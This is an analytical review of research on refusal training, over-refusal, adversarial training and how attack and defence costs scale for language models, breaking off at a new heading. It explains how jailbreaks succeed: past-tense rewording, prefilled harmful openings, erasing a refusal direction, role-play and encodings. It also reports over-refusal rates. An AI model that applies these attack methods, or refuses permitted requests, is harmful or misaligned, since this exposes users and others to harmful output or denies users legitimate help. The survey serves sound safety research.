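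The model gave many more useful responses without becoming less safe, which is evidence against a fixed trade-off between usefulness and safety. But the gain on OR-Bench was about half the gain on the researchers' own test, whose prompts came from the same process as the training data.

The scoring also makes it easier to do well on both safety and over-refusal. A cautious partial answer counts as safe if the request is harmful and as useful if the request is harmless, so a model that answered everything this way would score 100% on every test of both. The training responses follow much the same pattern. A cautious partial answer may well be the right way to handle an ambiguous request, but the score doesn't measure whether users get all the help they wanted.

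The models were also far from robust. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the new examples lowered the range of success rates for four published attacks only slightly, from 33.5%–87.0% to 27.5%–84.5%. Gupta and colleagues found severe over-refusal after reducing attack success to between 1% and 3%, and the results from Zhang, Xu and colleagues don't show that a developer can avoid over-refusal at that level of robustness.

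### When a flat curve is misleading

A curve can flatten because further training no longer helps or because the model already passes every case in the test. Qwen 2.5 7B, trained with the new examples, responded safely to every direct request in AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, so further training could not have improved that score. Yet the most effective of the four attacks obtained harmful answers to 84.5% of 200 requests from the same source.

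*Refuse without Refusal* reports a similar gap. With 256 bare refusals as safety data, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 2–3% of direct harmful requests but with an average of 25% of requests across four jailbreak-style test sets. A researcher who measured only direct requests would see compliance level off near zero and might conclude that the model needed no more safety data.

A test with no hard cases can also hide differences between training methods. On the smaller model in Gupta and colleagues' study, the hardest and random halves looked about equally effective, with attack success rates of 1.1% and 0.9%. After mixing raised both rates, the hardest half was clearly better, at 3.4% compared with 6.8%. To tell whether training has reached a ceiling or the test is too easy, researchers can try harder requests or stronger attacks on the same series of models. If more training still lowers the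 success rate on those, the first test was too easy.

The training data can run out of hard cases too. In the easier half of the larger model's prompts, 76% had produced a harmful response in at most 3 of 64 attempts. The model learns little from more prompts like these, so a curve may flatten even though new, harder examples would lower it again.

Measured over-refusal depends just as much on the test. Zhang, Xu and colleagues ran eight models on five sets of harmless prompts, and the average refusal rate ranged from about 6% on OR-Bench to 41% on their own set. For their own set, they kept only prompts that at least one of four models had refused, which made the test harder. The ranking of models also changed between sets. Llama 3.3 70B refused more often than Llama 3.1 8B on one of the older sets (15.6% compared with 8.8%) but less often on the new one (31.5% compared with 48.1%).

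Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues tested their retrained models on attacks held out of the training data, which is a better test than reusing the training attacks. But the held-out attacks came from published work, so the results don't show how well the models would resist adaptive attacks.

Errors by automated judges can also make progress appear to level off. Suppose a judge misses 30% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 3% of safe ones. If training lowers the true attack success rate from 20% to 2%, the measured rate falls only from 16.4% to 4.3%. If training then removes the remaining harmful responses, the measured rate stops at 3%, and the researcher mistakes the judge's false positives for a ceiling on refusal training.

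Judges in these studies make enough mistakes for this to matter. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues had people label responses to 1,000 requests and found that their judge agreed with individual raters about 78% of the time, excluding cases the raters called uncertain. The raters agreed with one another about 75% of the time, so some of the disagreement is over what counts as harmful. Zhang, Xu and colleagues found 92.5% agreement between their judge and the majority of nine annotators, on a different task with three categories.

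Gupta and colleagues used three judges, which reduced the risk from any one judge's errors, but the same judges also selected the safe responses for training. If all three miss some kind of harmful response, the model may learn to give it, and the test will count it as safe.

Studies also differ in what they count as a refusal. The over-refusal judge in *Refuse without Refusal* counts an answer with a safety warning as a refusal, while the scoring by Zhang, Xu and colleagues can count the same answer as useful. The two studies' refusal rates are therefore not comparable, even for similar models.

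Most of these experiments used open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the evidence on how the trade-off changes with size is mixed. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reports that smaller models need a larger share of safety data and make it harder to balance unsafe responses against false refusals. *Think Before Refusal* also found that larger models in the same family gained more from reflection. But in the experiments by Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model started over-refusing sooner than the 8-billion-parameter one. Kim and Kim repeated their comparison on models with 70 and 72 billion parameters and again found that bare refusals caused more over-refusal than reasons alone. Their result makes it more likely that the effect of wording carries over to larger models, but it doesn't establish how much safety data such a model needs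 before the benefit levels off.

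## Adversarial training and the race between attack and defence

The experiments on refusal data mostly trained each model once, on examples that researchers had collected in advance. Once a model resists most of those examples, training on similar ones teaches it little. Adversarial training keeps producing new examples by repeatedly attacking the current model and training it on the attacks that worked. But attackers can also use more resources, so the result depends on how quickly the resources each side needs increase.

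### How the training loop works

The most detailed measurements come from Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They trained classifiers, which sort text into one of two categories, and attacked them by adding a short string of tokens to each input. Each round of training has four steps:

1. Choose 200 ordinary training examples and search for a string to add to each that makes the current model choose the wrong category.
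2. Add the attacked examples, with their correct labels, to a pool that grows from round to round.
3. Draw 1,000 examples from the pool and the ordinary data, with at most 800 from the pool.
4. Train the model on these examples, save a copy, and attack the new model in the next round.

The first round mixes 200 attacked examples with 800 ordinary ones, and by the fourth round the proportions have reversed. After that, the sampling favours recent attacks and those the model handles worst. The search for strings also lengthens, from about 8 steps to 64, because a search of fixed length would soon stop finding attacks that work. The ordinary examples are there because without them a model forgets its original task, as Gleave (2024), one of the researchers, explained in the talk *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*

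The study used Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and newer Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. The six classification tasks were recognising spam, telling positive film reviews from negative ones, choosing the more helpful of two assistants, choosing the less harmful of two assistants, comparing passwords, and comparing the lengths of words. A seventh task tested whether Qwen2.5 chat models would answer harmful requests, but the researchers ran the training loop only on classifiers.

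They defined attack success as the share of inputs that a model classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. Each input has a known correct answer, so the classification results don't depend on an automated judge of harm.

On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut attack success from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. On the spam task, an attack using a millionth of the model's pretraining compute succeeded about half the time before adversarial training. After adversarial training that used a hundred-thousandth of the pretraining compute, it succeeded less than 10% of the time.

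Accuracy on ordinary inputs usually stayed the same or improved as the models became more robust. But these inputs didn't resemble attacks, and Gupta and colleagues found the worst over-refusal on harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks. The result is therefore only weak evidence against an over-refusal ceiling.

### What model size adds

Without adversarial training, larger classifiers were only sometimes more robust. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no apparent difference in comparing word lengths.

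The Qwen2.5 chat models did become steadily more robust with size. Howe and colleagues suspect this is because the chat models had already received safety training, and larger models learn more from each example of it.

An earlier study by Anthropic fits this explanation. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) had 324 crowdworkers make 38,961 attempts to get harmful text out of models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters, a kind of testing called red-teaming. Among models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the larger ones were harder to attack. Plain language models didn't show this trend, and neither did models that were only prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless.

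Ganguli and colleagues also tested a system that generated 16 responses and kept the two that a reward model rated least harmful. It was the hardest to attack at every model size, largely because it gave evasive answers, but its resistance didn't improve with size. So not all safety measures benefit from scale, and three sizes are too few to establish a precise trend for those that do.

More recent results also suggest that size alone doesn't make a model robust. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compares three reward models, apparently all without adversarial training, and the one with 3 billion parameters was generally more robust than those with 1 or 8 billion. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reports no statistically significant relation between size and robustness across seven language models,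 although a sample that small could easily miss one.

During adversarial training, larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but they used more compute overall because each round required more. For example, a model ten times larger that needs half as many rounds uses about five times as much compute. Large and small models improved at similar rates, so a large model that started out more robust kept its advantage but didn't extend it.

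### Attacks that the training did not include

A developer can't train on every attack that people will invent. Howe and colleagues therefore tested their classifiers against attacks that differed from the ones in training.

| Change from the training attack | Did the robustness carry over? |
| --- | --- |
| Twice as many search steps | Yes, at every size |
| A different and weaker search method | Yes, at every size |
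| String placed 90% of the way through the input | Mostly for larger models, less for smaller ones |
| String placed at the start of the input | Not reliably at any size |

The last test is discouraging because the attack had changed little. The string was as short as before and came from the same kind of search. The researchers ran this test only once per model because it took a lot of compute, but the failure appeared across model sizes.

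Training on a weak attack that used random strings also gave limited protection against a stronger, search-based attack. The stronger attack's success rate fell from above 95% to below 75% for small models, and large models improved less.

If more rounds of training against the old attack don't help with a new one, the training has reached a ceiling for the new attack. A developer might still get past that ceiling by adding the new attack to the training loop. Anticipating such attacks is harder, but larger models did better with the moved string, which suggests that scale helps somewhat.

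### What more defence costs the attacker

For each model size, Howe and colleagues compared the compute spent on adversarial training with the compute an attacker needs to reach a 2% success rate on a single input. They plotted both on logarithmic scales and drew trend lines, which correspond to the formula

attack compute = k × (defence compute)^s

Here k sets the starting level and s is the slope of the line. At a slope of 1, doubling the defence compute doubles the compute an attack needs. At an illustrative slope of 0.6, ten times the defence compute means an attack needs only about four times as much, since 10^0.6 is 3.98.

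| Slope | Increase in attack cost from ten times the defence | Defence needed to make attacks ten times as expensive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.14 | 1.4 times | 14 million times as much |
| 0.6 | 4 times | 46 times as much |
| 1 | 10 times | 10 times as much |
| 1.2 | 16 times | 7 times as much |

The top row roughly describes a developer who makes attacks 10% more expensive with each doubling of the training budget. The cost ceiling holds whenever the slope is below 1, but its practical importance depends on how far below.

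The trend lines had slopes below 1 at every model size, so if both sides double their compute, the attacker succeeds more often than before. The slopes were even less favourable to the defender when the test attack differed from the training attack. The published result is worse for the defender than the one Gleave described in the 2024 talk on an earlier version of the study, in which the compute needed for attack and defence rose in proportion.

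The slope alone doesn't determine which side can keep going. Gleave said that defence took orders of magnitude more compute than attack. Suppose defence uses a million units of compute and an attack needs one. At a slope of 0.6, increasing defence to ten million units raises the compute needed for an attack to four units, so the defender now uses 2.5 million times as much as the attacker, up from a million times. However, the attacker in this experiment had to use that compute again for every input, unlike someone with a universal jailbreak.

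Howe and colleagues nevertheless think that defence could eventually gain the advantage, because larger models had better trend lines. The invented numbers below show how this can happen even if each model's slope stays at 0.6.

| Model | Defence compute | Attack compute needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 100 | 1 |
| Small | 1,000 | 4 |
| Ten times larger | 1,000 | 12 |
| Ten times larger | 10,000 | 48 |

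A developer who keeps the small model and spends ten times as much raises the attack cost fourfold. If the developer also moves to the larger model, the same tenfold increase raises the attack cost twelvefold. In that case the attacker's cost grows faster than the defender's, with a log-log slope of about 1.08.

Part of this advantage arises because larger models take more compute to run. The attacks query the model at every step, so attacking a model ten times larger takes about ten times as much compute, even if the attack needs no more steps. The calculation also leaves out the compute used to pretrain the larger model. That is reasonable if the developer would have built the model anyway for its other abilities, but not if the developer built it to be more robust.

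Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed the public Pythia data with a method fixed in advance. The defence compute needed to get attack success below 10% grew as model size to the power 0.60, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78. This exponent relates defence compute to model size, so its match with the illustrative slope is a coincidence. A model ten times larger would need about four times as much compute for adversarial training but ten times as much for pretraining, so defence would take up a shrinking share of the total budget as models grow.

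Canale makes no claim about frontier models and gives a reason to be cautious about extrapolating to them. If defending a model means solving several problems that grow at different rates with model size, the fastest-growing one may be almost invisible in small models and dominate in large ones. A trend fitted to small models would then underestimate how hard large ones are to defend. The number of training rounds also varied with model size, from 60 for the smallest Pythia model to 5 for the largest.

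### From classifiers to chatbots

The projection's main weakness is that it comes from classifiers. A spam filter has two possible outputs, and adding a meaningless string to spam doesn't make it a legitimate message. A chatbot can respond to a harmful request in many ways, and an attacker can change the request's wording, context or apparent purpose. Gleave suggested that enough adversarial training might eliminate attacks based on odd strings, but that attacks resembling social engineering might work better on more capable models.

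Later tests on chat models support part of this worry. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) tested three attacks on Qwen2.5 chat models of different sizes. They measured the average compute per request, in trillions of operations, that the attacks needed to succeed on half of a set of harmful requests.

| Attack | 0.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion | Increase |
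| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search using the model's weights | 20 | 174 | 400 | 20 times |
| Rewriting by another language model | 16 | 34 | 39 | 2.5 times |
| Ready-made templates | 8 | 13 | 23 | 2.8 times |

The largest model has about 14 times as many parameters as the smallest, so much of the twentyfold increase in compute for the first attack comes from running each step on a larger model. An attacker who just wants an answer would use templates, and the extra size raised the compute needed for those less than threefold. The trend lines in the classifier study came mainly from a search that uses the weights, the type of attack for which size raised compute the most here.

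Ehghaghi and colleagues also compared a Qwen3 model with a version given additional reinforcement learning for safety. The success rate within ten attempts fell from 98% to 75% for the rewriting attack and from 86% to 83% for templates, but rose from 36% to 67% for the search that used the model's weights. In the Tulu 3 family, templates succeeded on 50% of requests after supervised fine-tuning and on 90% after two later training stages. A developer who measures robustness midway through training may therefore overestimate that of the finished model.

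These comparisons cover model size and training stages, but they don't measure how much more resources attacks need after repeated adversarial training. Canale found no paper that directly measured how the resources needed to reach a fixed level of safety grow with model size, and named the classifier study as one of the closest.

OpenAI has shown that an adversarial training loop can work on a frontier chatbot. In *GPT-Red* (2026), Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues describe training an attacking model and a varied group of defending models at the same time. The attacker earns a reward for a valid successful attack, and a defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing its original task. A defender that refused everything would fail its task, so the reward discourages over-refusal. As the defenders improve, the attacker has to find new methods, which become new training material.

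Wallace and colleagues used about as much compute as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning runs after pretraining. The attacker found working attacks against every earlier model in the GPT-5 series. OpenAI then used the attacker to train GPT-5.6, which was its most robust model against prompt injection at the time. In a prompt injection, untrusted text such as a web page gets a model to follow instructions that conflict with those of its user or developer. The project also covered jailbreaks, but most of the published work concerns prompt injection, so the project's success may not extend to harmful requests from users. The researchers write that robustness "remains far from solved".

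They give two reasons to train against an attacker that keeps adapting. Models quickly overfit to fixed collections of attacks, and an attacker that learns from each failure succeeds more often than one that uses the same number of queries on independent attempts. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) reports a similar benefit on smaller open models, where training against an attacker that kept learning improved safety by 17.33% more than training against a fixed one. When one method of adversarial training stops helping, the limit may therefore come from an attacker that has stopped adapting.

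### A longer record in image recognition

Researchers have used adversarial training on image classifiers for much longer, and there extra compute has helped little. In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) trained 320 models to sort small photographs into ten categories. The attacker could change every pixel slightly. The best accuracy under attack grew in proportion to training compute raised to the power 0.01, so ten times the compute would raise an accuracy of 58% to only about 59.3%. Going from 60% to 66% would take roughly 14,000 times as much compute.

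This exponent measures how accuracy changes when the permitted attack stays the same, so it isn't comparable with the slope between the resources needed for attack and defence. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, whereas the resources an attacker needs can rise indefinitely. The fit was also loose, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the best published result for one of their own configurations. Adding synthetic training images gave much better returns, so the poor trend depended partly on the data.

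Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, varied model size and the amount and quality of training data. A better combination raised the record for accuracy under attack from about 71% to 73.7%. Their formula predicted that accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited compute. They estimated that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 leading AI chips.

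Part of this apparent training ceiling comes from the test. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked images that their best model had misclassified. Assuming people would get all the other images right, the team estimated that human accuracy would also be about 90%. The team judged that the attack had altered 727 images so much that the original label no longer fitted. Without those images, the model's accuracy rose to 79.5% and the human estimate to 96.5%.

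Jailbreak tests can have the same fault. If an attacker rewords a harmful request until it is harmless, answering it is not a safety failure, but a judge that compares the answer with the original request may still count a successful jailbreak. More training shouldn't remove these false positives, and a developer who tried to remove them would teach the model to over-refuse.

### Reasoning for longer before answering

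A developer can also use more compute each time the model answers. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) had two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, reason for longer before responding. They did no adversarial training for the tasks they tested. They compare such training to "whack-a-mole", because developers train against known attacks and attackers then find others. Longer reasoning doesn't require the developer to know the attack in advance.

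More reasoning worked best as a defence when the rules were clear. In one set of tests, the attacker tried to make a model give a particular wrong answer to an arithmetic problem. More reasoning eventually drove the attacker's success rate towards zero for any fixed amount of attacker effort, although more attacker effort raised it again.

For harmful requests, longer reasoning helped against a fixed collection of 35 known jailbreaks. But when another language model revised its attack after each failure, it soon succeeded however long the defending model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this mostly to ambiguity. The attacker often removed the harmful intent from a request, so the answer might not have broken OpenAI's rules even though the judge counted it as harmful.

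They also asked 40 human testers to attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning. The testers needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, with 15.6 to 16.8 at the levels in between. When the researchers tried each successful prompt at the other levels, 36% worked at the lowest and 19% at the highest. Each level's average comes from only 20 successful prompts, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

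Unlike training, longer reasoning adds to the developer's costs on every request, including harmless ones. Some of that spending would be worthwhile anyway because it improves ordinary answers. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), which mostly tested small models that process images and text, suggests that extra reasoning is especially useful if training has made a model able to apply security rules while it answers. In that case, adversarial training and reasoning would complement each other.

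*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) reports similar tests on 12 open models. As the reasoning limit rose from 100 to 16,000 tokens, one model's resistance to prompt injection rose from about 35% to 75%, but resistance to harmful requests hardly changed. Qwen3 8B, for instance, refused about 70% of them throughout.

When Wu and colleagues also counted harmful content in the reasoning, resistance to harmful requests fell by 20% to 40% as the reasoning grew longer. Each additional token gives the model another chance to write something harmful. Developers can hide the reasoning from users, but attackers can sometimes reconstruct it. A model that uses tools while reasoning may also take a harmful action before it produces a final answer.

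## Too little training or the wrong kind

Developers have responded to jailbreaks with more refusal data, repeated adversarial training and longer reasoning. Whether doing more of this will keep helping depends on why refusal training fails. There are two broad explanations.

Refusal training may fail because developers do too little of it, so a model sees too few harmful prompts, in too few forms, to learn what they have in common. It may also fail because it is the wrong kind of training. In that case, it teaches the model something narrower than the developer intended, such as which phrase to open with, and further examples only reinforce this.

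Both explanations predict that training on an attack will make it less successful, so that result can't show which is right. Their predictions differ for attacks left out of the training. Suppose a developer trains one model on 1,000 examples of ten attacks and another on 10,000 examples of a hundred attacks, then tests both on a new attack that succeeded 60% of the time before the training. If the problem was too little training, the rate might fall to 40% for the first model and 15% for the second. If the problem was the wrong kind of training, the rate would stay near 60% for both, even as the familiar attacks stopped working. In that case, a few hundred examples of a different kind might help more than thousands of the old kind.

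The line between more varied training and a different kind of training isn't sharp. If the model's task is always to refuse at the start of its response, adding harmful prompts in new languages or styles only makes the training more varied. Teaching the model to stop partway through a harmful answer is a different kind of training, because ordinary refusal data contain no examples of that.

### Conflicting goals and gaps in coverage

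*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two failure modes that later research often starts from. The first is competing objectives, where a prompt sets the model's training to follow instructions and write plausible text against its training to refuse. The second is mismatched generalisation, where a harmful request takes a form, such as an unusual encoding, that the model learned to understand in pretraining but that safety training didn't cover.

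Competing objectives suggest the wrong kind of training, since the problem is in the goals the model is trained on. Mismatched generalisation could mean either too little training or the wrong kind. A gap in coverage is a shortage of varied examples, which suggests too little training, but the shortage will never end if models gain abilities faster than developers can write refusals for them.

Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo on 32 harmful prompts based on the developers' safety tests, and labelled the responses by hand. Most attacks worked on fewer than half of the prompts, but the best combination of simple attacks worked on 94% of them against GPT-4 and 84% against Claude. For every prompt and every model, at least one attack succeeded. The researchers then tried 317 further prompts that they hadn't seen when they designed the attacks. At least one of the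 three best attacks worked on 96% of these against GPT-4 and 99% against Claude.

Every role-play attack failed on Claude v1.3, which Anthropic had apparently trained to refuse harmful role-play. Claude also refused a harmless request presented in the same way. But other attacks succeeded, as we would expect if the training had taught Claude to reject a format rather than recognise harm. The evidence is indirect because the researchers couldn't inspect the model's training.

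They also argued that scale alone would not solve either problem. OpenAI's reinforcement learning for InstructGPT penalised the model for moving away from its starting point and rewarded it for still predicting pretraining text, so a larger model would face the same conflict. A larger model also understands more kinds of input, and each may be a new gap in its safety training. One attack using encoded requests succeeded on 3% of prompts for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which mostly couldn't read them, and on 34% for GPT-4. But the success rate of the best-known role-play attack fell from 97% on GPT-3.5 Turbo to 75% on GPT-4.

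Experiments by Howe and colleagues support the claim that scale alone is not enough, since larger models were reliably more robust only with safety training. The part of the argument about conflicting goals is weaker. The penalty for moving away from the starting model doesn't determine whether the trained model refuses or gives a harmful answer, and developers can make the penalty small.

A model that resists two attacks separately may still fail when an attacker combines them. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) extends the second failure mode to this case, because safety training did not cover the combination.

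### A change of tense

Safety training unsurprisingly misses some encoded text, which is unusual, but it can also miss a simple change of tense. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) reworded 100 harmful requests as questions about the past. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 1% of the direct requests and 57% of the requests after one rewording. With up to 20 rewordings per request, the rate was 88% for GPT-4o, 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 27% for Llama 3 8B.

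They compared this with an older attack that adds a string of characters to the request. Under the same judge, the older attack succeeded on 47% of requests for GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% for the newer GPT-4o, while changing the tense succeeded on 47% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65% for GPT-4o. However, the strings came from a search on a third model, so they may have failed on GPT-4o for reasons unrelated to safety training.

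R2D2, an open model, is a clearer case. Its developers had used adversarial training against that type of search, but changing the tense of requests raised its rate of harmful answers from 23% to 98%.

Some of these successes are less serious than they look. Asking how people once did something can be a legitimate question about history, and the judge may count a vague answer as harmful. The researchers measured success rates of 78% and 84% on OpenAI's early reasoning models, but many of the answers would have been of little use to an attacker.

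They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 requests, each paired with a refusal, and tested it on 50 other requests. Every run used the same 394 refusals, mixed with anywhere from about 900 to 19,000 ordinary conversations.

| Refusals as a share of training data | Attack success | Harmless borderline requests refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No extra training | 74% | 3% |
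| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

Fine-tuning on a few hundred past-tense examples closed the gap, even for requests that weren't in the training data. Both explanations predict this, so a better test would be to try a related rewording on the fine-tuned model. Questions about the future, for example, had worked on 25% of requests for the original GPT-3.5 Turbo. If training on the past tense also protected the model against these, it would have learned something broader than a rule about the past tense.

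Andriushchenko and Flammarion note that refusal training does tend to carry over to other languages. It therefore generalises well to some kinds of input and badly to others, and neither explanation lets us predict which.

### The first few words of a response

To look for the cause inside models, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared chat models with their base models in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They gave both the same harmful answers and measured how much their predictions for each next token differed. The difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards, so safety training had mainly changed how a response begins.

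The opening words of a refusal are often enough to prevent a harmful response. The base model Llama 2 7B gave harmful responses to 68.6% of 330 harmful instructions, but to only 2.1% when researchers started its responses with an apology and the first words of a refusal.

The weakness becomes clear if we split the probability of a harmful answer in two:

P(harmful answer) = P(harmful opening) × P(harmful continuation, given that opening)

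Suppose training lowers the chance of a harmful opening to 0.1% but leaves the chance that the model continues from one at 90%. In ordinary use, about 0.09% of answers are then harmful. But if an attacker can get a harmful opening some other way, the model still has a 90% chance of continuing. In the experiments, Llama 2 7B Chat gave harmful answers to 42.1% of requests when the researchers supplied five tokens of a harmful response, and to 57.0% when they supplied 40.

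Ordinary training does little to lower the second factor. People don't write example responses that start to explain a crime and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal never produces a harmful opening, so the reward model can't penalise what would follow one.

Qi and colleagues therefore trained the chat model on 256 safety examples. In about half of these, the refusal came after up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. The researchers also mixed in ordinary instructions to preserve the model's other behaviour.

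| Attack | Success before | Success after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five tokens of a harmful response supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Forty tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Added string, first set of requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Added string, second set | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, first set | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling settings, third set | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The retrained model did slightly worse on ordinary instructions, beating a reference model 49.5% of the time instead of 51.8%. Fine-tuning on harmful data could still undo its refusals.

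This is good evidence that ordinary refusal data are the wrong kind, because a tiny number of new examples also weakened two types of attack that they did not contain. The result also counts against the idea that competing objectives require a new training objective. Wei and colleagues had blamed some jailbreaks on the pressure to continue a response as it began, and the new examples greatly reduced that pressure with the same loss function. But the added strings still worked on almost a fifth of requests.

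In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) offer a reason for the shallowness. Training pushes up the score of each correct token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. At p = 1% the push is 0.99, and at p = 90% it is 0.1. Once a response has begun as a refusal, even a base model is likely to continue it, so training on the later tokens changes the model little. Their theorem assumes that these later tokens' probabilities approach 100%. In the two base models they measured, the probabilities were nearer 50%, where the push is still half its maximum, so the effect is probably real but weaker than in the theorem.

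*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also attributes the problem to weak learning at later tokens, and argues that imitation, reinforcement learning and DPO all share this weakness. If so, switching between these methods or adding more refusals of the usual form won't fix it.

Training a model to recover from a bad opening may not be enough either. Lyu and colleagues report that a short harmful passage can redirect a model even after a long stretch of refusal. They propose training models to recover at any point in a response, and a first version made models more resistant to this attack. This training is broader than that of Qi and colleagues, though it also looks a little like another patch.

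Even researchers who study this weakness don't always distinguish too little training from the wrong kind. In *Align in Depth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that from the second to the eighth token of a harmful answer, Llama 3 8B Instruct was about as likely as its base model to continue, and at times more likely. They suspect the cause is too few training examples in which a harmful opening leads to a safe ending, a shortage that more ordinary refusals wouldn't fix.

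Fine-tuning doesn't have to be shallow. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) reports that safety training based on reasoning changes a model's predictions throughout its responses to harmful prompts but changes them little on general prompts. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current models as shallow. Its method keeps the change near the start of the response but has the model assess the request there before it replies. If that works, how many tokens training affects may matter less than whether the model makes a sound decision in them.

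### When a jailbreak resembles a harmless request

The first tokens of a response depend on how the model has processed the prompt. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) studied this processing in small models trained on an artificial language. Each input combined a task with a subject, because neither is harmful alone. For example, the task "design" is harmful when the subject is "bomb" but not when it is "bicycle".

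Researchers compared three training methods and found that each made a small change to the weights that acted almost entirely on unsafe inputs. As a result, the activations for safe and unsafe inputs formed separate clusters. Successful jailbreaks had activations much like those of safe inputs, so the change hardly affected them. The researchers found similar clusters in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. However, they analysed only successful jailbreaks, so their results don't cover the ones that the models recognised and refused.

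Without any new training, Jain and colleagues also moved the weights further in the direction that safety training had moved them. This made the weakest of the three methods substantially more robust to jailbreaks and preserved performance on safe inputs. Stronger training methods separated the clusters more widely and made models harder to attack. Both results suggest that ordinary safety training is sometimes too weak.

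More of the same training could stop weak jailbreaks without stopping strong ones. Suppose the weight change pushes a plain harmful request 10 units towards refusal, a weak jailbreak 2 units and a harmless request 0.1, and the model refuses at 5. Tripling the change moves the weak jailbreak to 6, so the model refuses it, while the harmless request reaches only 0.3. But if a stronger jailbreak gets the same 0.1 as a harmless request, any change large enough to block it would block the harmless request too. The strongest jailbreaks in the study were close to this case.

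### Recognising harm without refusing

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for the internal signal that produces a refusal in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They compared each model's average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. The difference between the two averages is a direction in activation space. Erasing this direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones, including, in one case, a request to list the health benefits of yoga.

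Erasing the direction barely affected the models' other abilities. In the largest model of each family, scores on a general knowledge test changed by at most 1.4 percentage points. Refusal training had apparently added a mechanism for refusing that was largely separate from the models' knowledge and other abilities.

Even a model with excellent judgement must either refuse or answer, and that decision might also appear as a single direction, so finding one doesn't prove that the training was bad. The quality of the judgement depends on what controls the direction. Arditi and colleagues had less evidence about this. They found that one adversarial string suppressed the direction in one small model, leaving it about as weak as for harmless requests.

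Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, later found several directions that control refusal independently, and whole regions in which every direction controls refusal. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, found different directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of unclear requests and of tasks beyond the model's abilities. Amplifying any of these directions had nearly the same effect, making the model refuse more harmful requests and more harmless ones. The choice of direction mostly changed how the model refused. Developers who only amplify refusal should therefore expect more over-refusal, whichever direction they use.

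*Minionese* (2026) summarises work by Zhao and colleagues in which a jailbreak suppressed a model's refusal, though the model could still represent the request as harmful. This doesn't fit a simple reading of Jain and colleagues' work, that the model processes successful jailbreaks as if they were safe.

Both patterns seem to occur, so no single internal failure explains all jailbreaks. *HARC* (2026) compared how three attacks affected the two signals as the model read the prompt. A role-play attack suppressed the refusal signal but left the harm signal intact. An attack that disguises requests as code suppressed both. The third attack, in which another language model rewrites the request, reduced the harm signal but activated the refusal signal, and the model still complied. An earlier study, *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024), found that successful jailbreaks reduced the harm signal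 in most models, but the attacks that reduced it most weren't the most successful.

If a model still represents a request as harmful, better training might connect that signal to refusal. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) shows that simply amplifying the signal was a poor way to do this in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. A monitor reading the signal caught every harmful prompt under one attack, with no false alarms. But at the best settings, amplification restored refusal on 71–83% of harmful prompts and also made the model refuse 40–50% of harmless ones.

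Restoring refusal isn't quite the same as preventing harm, either. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026), a model refused almost equally often under two versions of an attack (23.6% and 23.7%), but gave harmful help 50.5% of the time under one and 65.8% under the other.

### What jailbreaks say about a model's values

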